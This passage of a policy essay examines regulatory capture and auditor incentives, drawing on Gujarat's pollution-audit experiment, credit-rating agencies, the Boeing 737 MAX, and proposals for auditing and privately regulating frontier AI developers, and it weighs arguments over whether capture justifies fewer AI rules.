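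To see how honest ordinary audits were, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants broke the limit. The colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would look compliant without looking too good:

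| Share of soot and dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

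Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

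The share of plants that met the limits hardly rose. The reductions seem to have come mainly from the dirtiest plants, which moved closer to the limits without reaching them. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off utilities, for plants far above the limits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off about a tenth of the plants at least once. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored the results.

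The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else may have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argued that the parts depend on one another. Re-checks do little if auditors can still win clients by being lenient. If nobody checks the work, a plant can still bribe an auditor who is paid more. An assigned auditor will still skip the sampling if the fee doesn't cover it.

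In 2013 the researchers knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### Rating agencies and the 737 MAX

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose which agencies would rate them and paid for the ratings. Many official rules relied on these ratings, for example to decide what a pension fund could buy. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that would rate it highest, much as lenders could choose their own supervisor. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

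Bad forecasts explain some of this, since many investors who had no ratings to sell also expected house prices to keep rising. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the payments mattered. In one, an agency's staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than its staff who dealt with new business, and the gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

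The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, a system close to Gujarat's. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it. Most issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on the agency's behalf, although Boeing pays them and controls their careers. During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

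Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful late in development, and key FAA engineers later told government investigators that they hadn't known about the change. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. According to a congressional report, Boeing surveyed its staff with delegated powers in 2016, and 39 percent of those who responded had perceived potential undue pressure.

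This doesn't show that delegation always fails, since American regulators had relied on it for decades while flying became much safer. Boeing also deceived the FAA's own officials. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, put much of the blame on the government. The FAA was badly underfunded, and inspectors had repeatedly warned before the crashes that its oversight was inadequate. They also noted that rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. In both cases the government relied on others to do the checking and didn't supervise them enough.

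### Audits of AI developers

Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, with fines for violations. Developers therefore can't lawfully skip an audit when they expect a bad result. But an auditor usually counts as independent if it has no ties to its client beyond the audit, and Gujarat's auditors were separate firms too. Requiring audits does not by itself create any of the four conditions that the experiment introduced. Unless the state also assigns the auditors, pools their fees and re-checks their work, developers will be in much the same position as Gujarat's plants under the old system.

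AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register can help to exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, and a state would need one before it could assign auditors at random. But if firms still choose their own auditors, they can pick the most lenient on the register. Gujarat had certified its auditors for years, and they still submitted false readings.

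In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on AI, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it can't force a company to accept an auditor it dislikes or to act on a bad report. A board committee could still make the company do either, but its members are directors of the company that would have to pay for the remedy.

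The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed in their companies should have much better access than an auditor who visits once a year and sees what the company has prepared. Someone who works there can notice that staff have skipped a test or ignored a warning. But the promise is voluntary, so each company can influence who comes in, what they see and how long they stay. Anthropic has already dropped one safety commitment that became hard to keep. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a developer depends on its goodwill for access, and could lose it after a damaging report.

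It also matters who receives the results. Gujarat's regulator got every audit report directly. If an AI auditor reports only to the developer, the government sees the results only if the developer passes them on. A public summary would help, but it might have to leave out details that could help someone steal or misuse a model, so officials would need a fuller version.

Re-checking might be easier for AI than for pollution, because a river changes from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. But the Gujarat plants' pollution could be measured with standard instruments against numerical limits, whereas two competent teams can disagree about how dangerous an AI model is because one found a better way to draw out its abilities. A bonus for matching another team's results could therefore encourage auditors to use the most common tests instead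 of the best ones. A government testing institute could repeat a sample of the tests and look for dangers that the first team missed.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose a market of private regulators that would do more than audit. These firms, each licensed by the government, would write detailed requirements for AI companies, monitor them and penalise violations. Every company the law covers would have to buy these services from one of them. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the methods to the private regulators.

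They argue that existing approaches have two weaknesses. Officials lack the technical knowledge to turn a word like "fair" into something an engineer can test. When officials leave the details to industry standards bodies, people whom voters can't remove make political choices. A market would attract investors and engineers to regulation, while elected governments kept control of its goals.

One of their examples is a system to reduce the risk that AI models help someone make a biological weapon:

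1. The government announces a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company.
2. A group of experts at the licensing agency judges whether each applicant's methods can give high confidence that a model won't help with such weapons.
3. Developers choose among the companies that pass, and those companies try to make the models produce dangerous help.
4. The experts keep reviewing the testing companies and revise the standard as they learn more.

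One objection to private regulators is that developers would hire the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They propose requiring every licensed regulator to achieve the same outcomes, so that companies could shop for price and efficiency but not for weaker protection. The government would assess regulators before licensing them, audit them afterwards, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that fell short. It might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and regulators would have a reason to report rivals that won clients by cheating.

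This works best where the government can measure outcomes. Officials can compare regulators after a year by counting car accidents, but they can't do this with AI-assisted pandemics, because there may be none for decades and then one. They would have to judge whether a regulator's tests were good enough, which takes much of the expertise that governments are short of. Hadfield and Clark concede that the government would still need its own experts and a robust budget, and that the proposal can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

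Frontier AI may also have too few customers for such a market. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, those companies can't support several competing regulators. The government might then hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence because nobody else could do the work. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to buy these services. He and Hadfield first proposed the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

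*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and people could still sue over harm caused by its own use of a model. SB 813, another California bill from 2025, originally proposed a similar exchange, with the attorney general choosing the private bodies.

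In reply to the objection about lenient regulators, Ball argues that a careful developer would avoid a private body that also certified careless ones. If the commission revokes a body's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses its protection. To keep the bodies independent, he suggests limiting how many of their staff come from the AI industry, making them sell their shares in AI companies, and keeping recent industry employees off their boards.

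The threat of revocation will work only if the commission would carry it out often enough. Suppose a lenient body saves each developer $30 million a year, and losing protection would cost each one $1 billion. If the chance of revocation is 5 percent a year, the expected loss is $50 million and developers will stay away. If it is 2 percent, the expected loss is $20 million and they will sign up. Revocation would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong, and the more developers a body certified, the more of them would lobby to save its licence. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, which makes it easier to justify but weakens it as a deterrent.

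Legal protection has another drawback. Lawsuits brought out the documents that revealed what DuPont knew about PFOA, and fewer lawsuits would mean fewer such discoveries. Ball replies that courts are a poor way to govern misuse of AI. Almost no injury cases reach trial, about half the money goes to lawyers and other costs, and judges and juries with no special knowledge would end up writing the first safety standards. He would also accept weaker protection, such as a version that doesn't cover the largest disasters. Developers could then still be sued over those disasters, although they might be unable to pay for the harm.

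Few of these arrangements meet the conditions that worked in Gujarat:

| | Can the firm choose its checker? | Does the firm pay? | Who re-checks the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | No | No, a central pool does | Engineering colleges |
| Rating agencies before 2008 | Yes | Yes | Nobody officially |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Largely | Yes | The FAA, in part |
| SB 315 | Yes, unless the state assigns auditors | Yes, unless the state pools fees | Nobody, unless the state arranges it |
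| AB 1405 | Yes, from a register | Yes | Nobody routinely, though people can complain |
| White House Accord and embedded evaluators | Nothing enforceable prevents it | Nothing enforceable prevents it | Nobody with legal powers |
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes, from a licensed list | Yes | The licensing agency |
| Ball, and SB 813 as introduced | Yes, from a licensed list | Presumably | The commission or attorney general |

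The licensing proposals provide the strongest supervision of auditors, but they still let firms choose who audits them. This is deliberate, because competition for clients is supposed to produce cheaper and better methods. It also makes the proposals depend almost entirely on the government's willingness to take licences away.

### Paying a regulator that finds nothing

Even a private regulator that doesn't need to please its clients may have little reason to do good work. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied how a government should pay private regulators if it can't easily tell good ones from bad. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe work. AI companies see the regulator's choice and then decide whether to do safety work. A company that skips it develops its system faster and is more likely to win the market,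 but may cause a disaster.

Bova and colleagues warn that a bounty incentive, which pays regulators for each unsafe company they catch, undermines itself. If a good regulator deters every company from acting unsafely, it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then has no reason to pay for good methods, and once it stops using them, the companies become careless again. A flat payment doesn't help either, because a lazy regulator would collect it too.

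They recommend a vigilant incentive, under which the government always pays the regulator unless it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose good methods cost $1 million and deter every company from being unsafe, while a regulator with poor methods deters and catches nobody. The government offers $3 million and has a 50 percent chance of discovering that a regulator has missed something:

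| | Good methods | Poor methods |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | Loses $1 million | Earns nothing |
| Flat payment | Earns $2 million | Earns $3 million |
| Vigilant incentive | Earns $2 million | Earns $1.5 million on average |

Only the vigilant incentive makes good methods more profitable. In general, if g is the payment, m is the chance that the government notices a miss and c is the cost of good methods, a regulator will invest in them when

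m × g > c

With these numbers, m has to be above one in three. If the government never looks, m is zero and no payment is large enough. Bova and colleagues likewise concluded that the government itself has to keep watching the industry. They also warned against paying regulators too much unless a failure would do great harm to other people, because high payments might lead regulators to slow down AI systems that pose little risk.

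Gujarat's accuracy bonuses similarly paid auditors as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one, so auditors didn't need to find violations to be paid well.

The model is less reassuring about lenient regulators. It matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies look for a lenient one, so it leaves out the main objection to the market it supports. Its simulations also assume 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than exist at the frontier. In the model, companies can see how thorough a regulator is before they decide how careful to be. A real developer might misjudge this and be careful under a weak regulator or take risks under a strong one.

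A government could combine the two approaches by charging developers a levy, assigning licensed evaluators at random and paying them for accuracy. Evaluators would then compete on accuracy rather than for clients, which would remove the incentive to be lenient but also some of the pressure to keep costs down. Random assignment would also be hard while only a few organisations can test the most advanced models, since the same evaluator would soon return to the same developer. Every new evaluator would need access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so even an honest developer would have a reason to want a say in which evaluator it gets.

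## What makes a regulator harder to capture, and does capture argue for fewer AI rules?

Private auditors and regulators need a government body to supervise them, and firms can try to influence that body too. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, argued that many American agencies resist capture better than people think, and that officials had been preventing it for decades without knowing it. Most of the safeguards against capture give somebody outside the industry the information, money or legal power to object.

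### Someone else at the table

In 1991 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party to the dealings between a regulator and a firm. A public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations, and have the same power to sue the firm. In the Laffont–Tirole model, a firm profits by buying an official's silence. That silence is worth much less if a second body has the same evidence and can act on it. Groups would also compete for the role, so a rival could replace one that grew too friendly with the firm.

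Their case was mostly theoretical. Some of the closest evidence comes from American workplaces, where a workers' representative may accompany a safety inspector. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionised workplaces were inspected more often and more closely, and faced higher penalties. This fits the theory, though unions may also be more common where work is dangerous.

A zealous group can block a sensible compromise, and a firm can try to win over the group as well as the regulator. Giving the group full information is also riskier with frontier AI than with factory safety, because the information would include details that could help someone steal or misuse a model. The government would have to vet the group's members, which gives officials some control over the people meant to monitor them.

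A more modest version is a publicly funded office that argues for consumers. Most American states have one for electricity and other utilities. Such an office avoids Olson's free-rider problem because everyone has to pay for it. The economist Stephen Littlechild found in 2009 that settlements negotiated by Florida's office accounted for about three-quarters of the value of the state's utility rate cuts between 1976 and 2002. The state's commission might have ordered some of those cuts anyway.

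Moss and Carpenter cited research on insurance regulation by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, who found that such programmes work best when the representatives share one purpose and combine expertise with public legitimacy. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills, but the people AI affects include job applicants, artists, parents and anyone who might die in a pandemic, so an AI advocate would have to choose among them.

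### Review by courts and the White House

Federal judges have life tenure and hear from weak parties as well as strong ones. They can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning or evidence is poor. But a court acts only after the agency has, and only if someone with the legal right to sue does so. The NRDC's suit over leaded petrol shows how much a lawsuit can achieve when a campaign group has good lawyers.

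The White House also reviews major rules, through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, two legal scholars in Moss and Carpenter's volume, argued that this office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry and applies the same cost-benefit analysis to all of them. But a 2015 study of more than 1,500 rules, by the political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, found that a rule was more likely to change during White House review when only business groups had lobbied, and found no such effect for public-interest groups.

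Both kinds of review slow agencies down and mainly test the rules that agencies issue. They therefore protect better against rules that shut out competitors than against an agency's failure to write a needed rule. The offshore regulator never required the pressure test that BP's crew misread, so reviewers had no draft rule to examine. Livermore and Revesz wanted the White House to review agencies' inaction too. Publicity can also prompt regulators to act. Moss and Carpenter cited a study in which mine-safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters.

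### Several regulators at once

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that capture is harder when a firm has to win over two agencies instead of one. They added that each agency then holds only part of the information, which leaves it less room to do favours.

American banking allows an unusually good comparison of two regulators. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have alternated inspections of most state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the state and federal examiners' ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Because a fixed schedule determined which examiner came next, weak banks couldn't arrange to get the more lenient one.

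Federal and state examiners rated banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so they partly undid the federal decisions. Their ratings differed most on a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. After federal examinations, banks held more capital and admitted to more bad loans, but their lending grew no more slowly.

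Leniency seems to have done harm. States with softer examiners had more bank failures, and their banks had more trouble repaying bailout money from the financial crisis. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was about 40 percent more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues conceded that they couldn't prove the leniency had caused these outcomes, and that the ideal number of troubled banks isn't zero.

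They tested three explanations for the leniency:

- Concern for the local economy had the most support. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, its examiners were about 50 percent more lenient relative to federal ones.
- Lack of skill had some support. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget made no clear difference.
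- Corruption had almost none. Leniency was unrelated to a state's record of official misconduct. Examiners were actually tougher in states where more of them later got jobs in finance.

In an earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) said capture explained some of the differences between states, but they dropped this claim from the later version. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent them formal comments on that draft. State regulators also complained that two of the four authors worked for Federal Reserve banks. Those ties are a fair reason to want a second study, but the rotation makes it hard to attribute the gap to which banks each side happened to see.

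Before the rotation began, federal and state examiners both inspected these banks in the same year. When they started taking turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar national banks, whose supervision hadn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the stricter regulator had lost some control. Adding a second regulator therefore strengthens supervision if either one can act alone, but weakens it if the lenient regulator's inspections replace the strict one's.

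State AI laws mostly work in the first way. A developer that does business in both California and New York has to satisfy both states, even if one is lenient. This would change if each state accepted the other's review in place of its own. The value of having more than one regulator is also a reason to prefer a federal floor to full pre-emption, which would leave developers with only one regulator to win over.

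The bank study gives a reason to worry about California, where several leading developers have their headquarters. State officials who care about jobs and tax revenue may go easy on them, especially in a recession. But Washington wouldn't necessarily be stricter. Federal bank examiners could be tough because one state's economy mattered less to them, whereas the White House sees AI companies as vital to the whole country and campaigned against Utah's bill.

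Several regulators also need several sets of experts. Moss and Carpenter drew on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty to argue that in complex industries, dividing oversight can leave each agency with less expertise and make it more dependent on the firms it regulates. A small state office, for example, probably couldn't test a frontier model. Agarwal and colleagues suggested "tripwires" that would bring in a more distant regulator at critical moments. For AI, a serious incident could automatically trigger an investigation by a second body with its own testers.

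### Where the staff go next

Limits on the revolving door usually ban former officials from lobbying their old agency for a year or more, or from working for a firm they oversaw. These limits make it harder for a firm to reward a friendly official with a job. But if industry jobs go mainly to skilled officials, as the bank study suggests, a strict ban may drive away the people an agency most needs.

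Officials care about limits on the jobs they can take after leaving government. In the United States, some of these limits apply only above a certain salary. The economists Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found an unusual number of federal employees paid just below that level, which suggests that some gave up pay to stay free to take those jobs. They also found that such officials issued fewer and less costly rules. These findings support the worry about capture, but they also show that officials can easily avoid a restriction with a salary threshold.

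A long ban would be especially harmful in AI, where a researcher's knowledge can go out of date after two years away from the leading models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British government's AI testing institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of favouritism. A narrower rule could let officials take technical jobs in the industry but bar them from lobbying their former colleagues or working on cases they had handled.

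### Who pays the regulator

An agency that depends on a yearly vote of the legislature can lose its budget when it annoys an industry with allies there. An agency funded by fees avoids this risk but may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. State bank supervisors charge fees that rise with a bank's size, while the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer charge nothing for examinations. State supervisors were more lenient toward larger banks. The fees could explain this, but so could the fact that larger banks employ more people and are harder to understand.

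Drug regulation is the hardest case to judge. Companies' fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human medicines. But no single payment buys an approval, because a company pays the fee, more than $4 million for a typical new drug, whether or not the agency approves the drug. The company also can't switch to another American regulator, as Countrywide did with its bank charter.

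The fees also give the industry influence over review deadlines, because the law behind them expires every five years and the FDA negotiates the deadlines with the companies before each renewal. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data and found a weaker link. Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews also saved lives, so the deadlines may have done more good than harm even if Carpenter was right.

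For AI, a legislature could get most of the benefit by charging every large developer a levy fixed in law. The agency would then have a steady income that it didn't need to renegotiate. Developers would still try to influence the legislature that sets the levy, but they would have fewer chances.

### Experts of its own

An agency with its own specialists doesn't have to accept a company's account of its product. In Moss and Carpenter's volume, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. He found the health agencies more independent, partly because they had built their own scientific expertise. The bank study suggests that training matters more than headcount.

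Britain and the United States launched AI testing institutes in November 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, started with £100 million and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what the leading developers pay. The American one, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, started with about $10 million and a much smaller team.

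Both institutes can find dangers that a developer missed or played down, and neither relies on developers for its budget. But they test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked an institute's findings could offer less access next time. Neither institute has been able to block a release. They also sit inside government departments that want their countries to lead in AI, so ministers who share the companies' aims could still influence them. When the American institute was renamed, the commerce secretary presented the change as a move away from regulation.

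A law giving such an institute the right to test any frontier model would remove the first weakness. Giving its director a fixed term and the power to publish results without a minister's approval would reduce the second.

### Letting insurers and employees do some of the work

Liability law lets people who have been harmed do part of the enforcement by suing, and a company can't easily lobby all of them. Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Governments can address this by requiring insurance, which gives an insurer a reason to inspect the company and charge it more for risky practices.

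There is good evidence that this can work. Michigan once used a state fund to cover leaks from underground fuel tanks, and the fund didn't charge owners according to risk. After the state made owners rely on private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20 percent, according to a 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. Insurers charged more for old tanks, so owners replaced them sooner.

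Insurers could price coverage for those tanks because thousands had already leaked. They have no such record for AI catastrophes, and they would probably refuse to cover the largest ones or demand a cap on liability. Congress set such a cap for the nuclear industry in 1957, limiting what a company would have to pay for an accident. Compulsory insurance therefore looks more useful for common AI harms, such as agents breaking into computer systems, than for the rare disasters that worry people most.

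Employees can raise the alarm before anyone is harmed. In a 2010 study of large corporate frauds, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of those in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, compared with 14 percent in other industries. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't pay them. Rewards would also attract some false reports, which an agency's few experts would have to spend time investigating.

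### The argument for leaving AI alone

Some people conclude from the history of capture that governments should write few AI rules or none. In outline, the argument goes:

1. AI regulation will be captured.
2. Captured regulation is worse than no regulation.
3. So governments shouldn't regulate AI.

Dickinson (2026), a law professor, gives a careful version of this argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dickinson thinks legislators can't know enough about a fast-changing technology to regulate it well. They need to know how companies adjust their systems and how people use them, and much of this isn't written down. So legislators ask the leading companies, which recommend standards that match what they already do. Smaller rivals with different methods then struggle to comply.

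Metcalf (2025) likewise warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. R Street, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in Yandle's story, whose sincere fears serve the bootleggers.

Dickinson wants courts to restrain AI developers by applying general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts, which cover new technologies without anyone having to predict them. He thinks new laws should be rare, modest and general. He also argues that special rules can weaken general ones. For example, a 1996 American law protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, while a printed magazine gets no such protection.

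### Will AI rules be captured?

Companies certainly influence AI rules, but the first premise is a much stronger claim. They got softer laws in California and New York, yet both states still impose binding duties on them, and Congress hasn't pre-empted state laws as the industry wanted. In ProMarket, Carpenter wrote that capture isn't inevitable and rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation.

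He also suggested looking for capture by comparing what an agency does with what the statute was meant to achieve. That would help once agencies start enforcing AI laws, but it would miss much of the influence so far, because companies have mostly tried to shape the statutes themselves.

Dickinson's main example is California's privacy law of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off. Lobbyists softened the definitions, and large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson writes that the choice is "between the status quo and whatever Google might wish the law to be". But he grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights, so on his own account this may well be only weak capture.

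### Is a captured rule worse than none?

Moss and Carpenter's test for strong capture makes the second premise easier to examine. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs and C the value that capture takes away. Let η be the net benefit that the rule has to reach to be worth choosing over the alternative. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI rule would bring $10 billion of benefits at a cost of $3 billion, and that lobbying removes $4 billion of its value, leaving the public with $3 billion. If the alternative is no protection at all, η is zero and the capture is weak, because the public still gains from the rule. But if the rule replaces lawsuits under general law that would have provided $5 billion, the same lobbying amounts to strong capture, because the public would be $2 billion better off without the rule.

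Dickinson's argument depends on how well general law would work and whether a new rule displaces it. His case is strong for fraud and defamation, where victims usually know that someone has harmed them and can sue for damages. It is weak for catastrophes that no company could pay for and for harms that people can't trace. For decades, DuPont's neighbours had the right to sue but didn't know what was in their water.

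Most frontier AI laws so far add to general law without replacing it. A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't stop an injured person from suing. Even if lobbyists stretch a reporting deadline from three days to fifteen, the public usually still learns more than it would with no duty to report. These rules give officials and courts information that only the companies had, which reduces the ignorance that Dickinson complains about.

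Strong capture is more likely when a law takes away a protection that people already have. For example, a federal statute could override state laws and give developers immunity from lawsuits while requiring little of them in return. The public would be worse off than before, even if the statute's supporters called it regulation. A licensing system could do similar damage if only the three or four largest companies could get a licence, unless the gain in safety justified the loss of competition.

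The argument also wrongly treats the absence of rules as neutral, because companies that lobby to stop a law, as many did with SB 1047, get what they want when it fails.

### Two fears that need different remedies

Dickinson and R Street mainly fear that rules will entrench the leading companies. Birhane and colleagues fear the reverse, that companies will hollow out the rules, and they see the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Both groups call the danger capture, so it is easy to miss that a remedy for one can make the other worse:

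| Measure | If rules keep out rivals | If lobbying weakens rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small developers | Helps | May open a loophole |
| Make rules expire unless legislators renew them | Helps | Gives lobbyists a regular chance to kill them |
| Let campaign groups sue an agency that misses deadlines | Does little | Helps |
| Give the regulator its own testers | Helps it reject standards written to suit one company | Helps it catch false claims |
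| Repeal the rules | Helps | Finishes the lobbyists' work |

Moss and Carpenter take a third position, that governments should regulate and build in safeguards against capture. Wei and colleagues take a similar view of AI. They recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, greater transparency, and better access for civil society groups. The weakness of this position is that the industry also puts pressure on the legislators who would have to adopt the safeguards, and a company that can weaken a safety rule can also try to cut the budget of the office that enforces it.

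Even so, legislators can match safeguards to the kind of rule. A licence to train or release models creates a barrier by design, so it needs published criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal for newcomers. A duty to report incidents costs a small company little and shuts out almost nobody. The main danger is that nobody will enforce it, so money is better spent on investigators and whistleblower protection.
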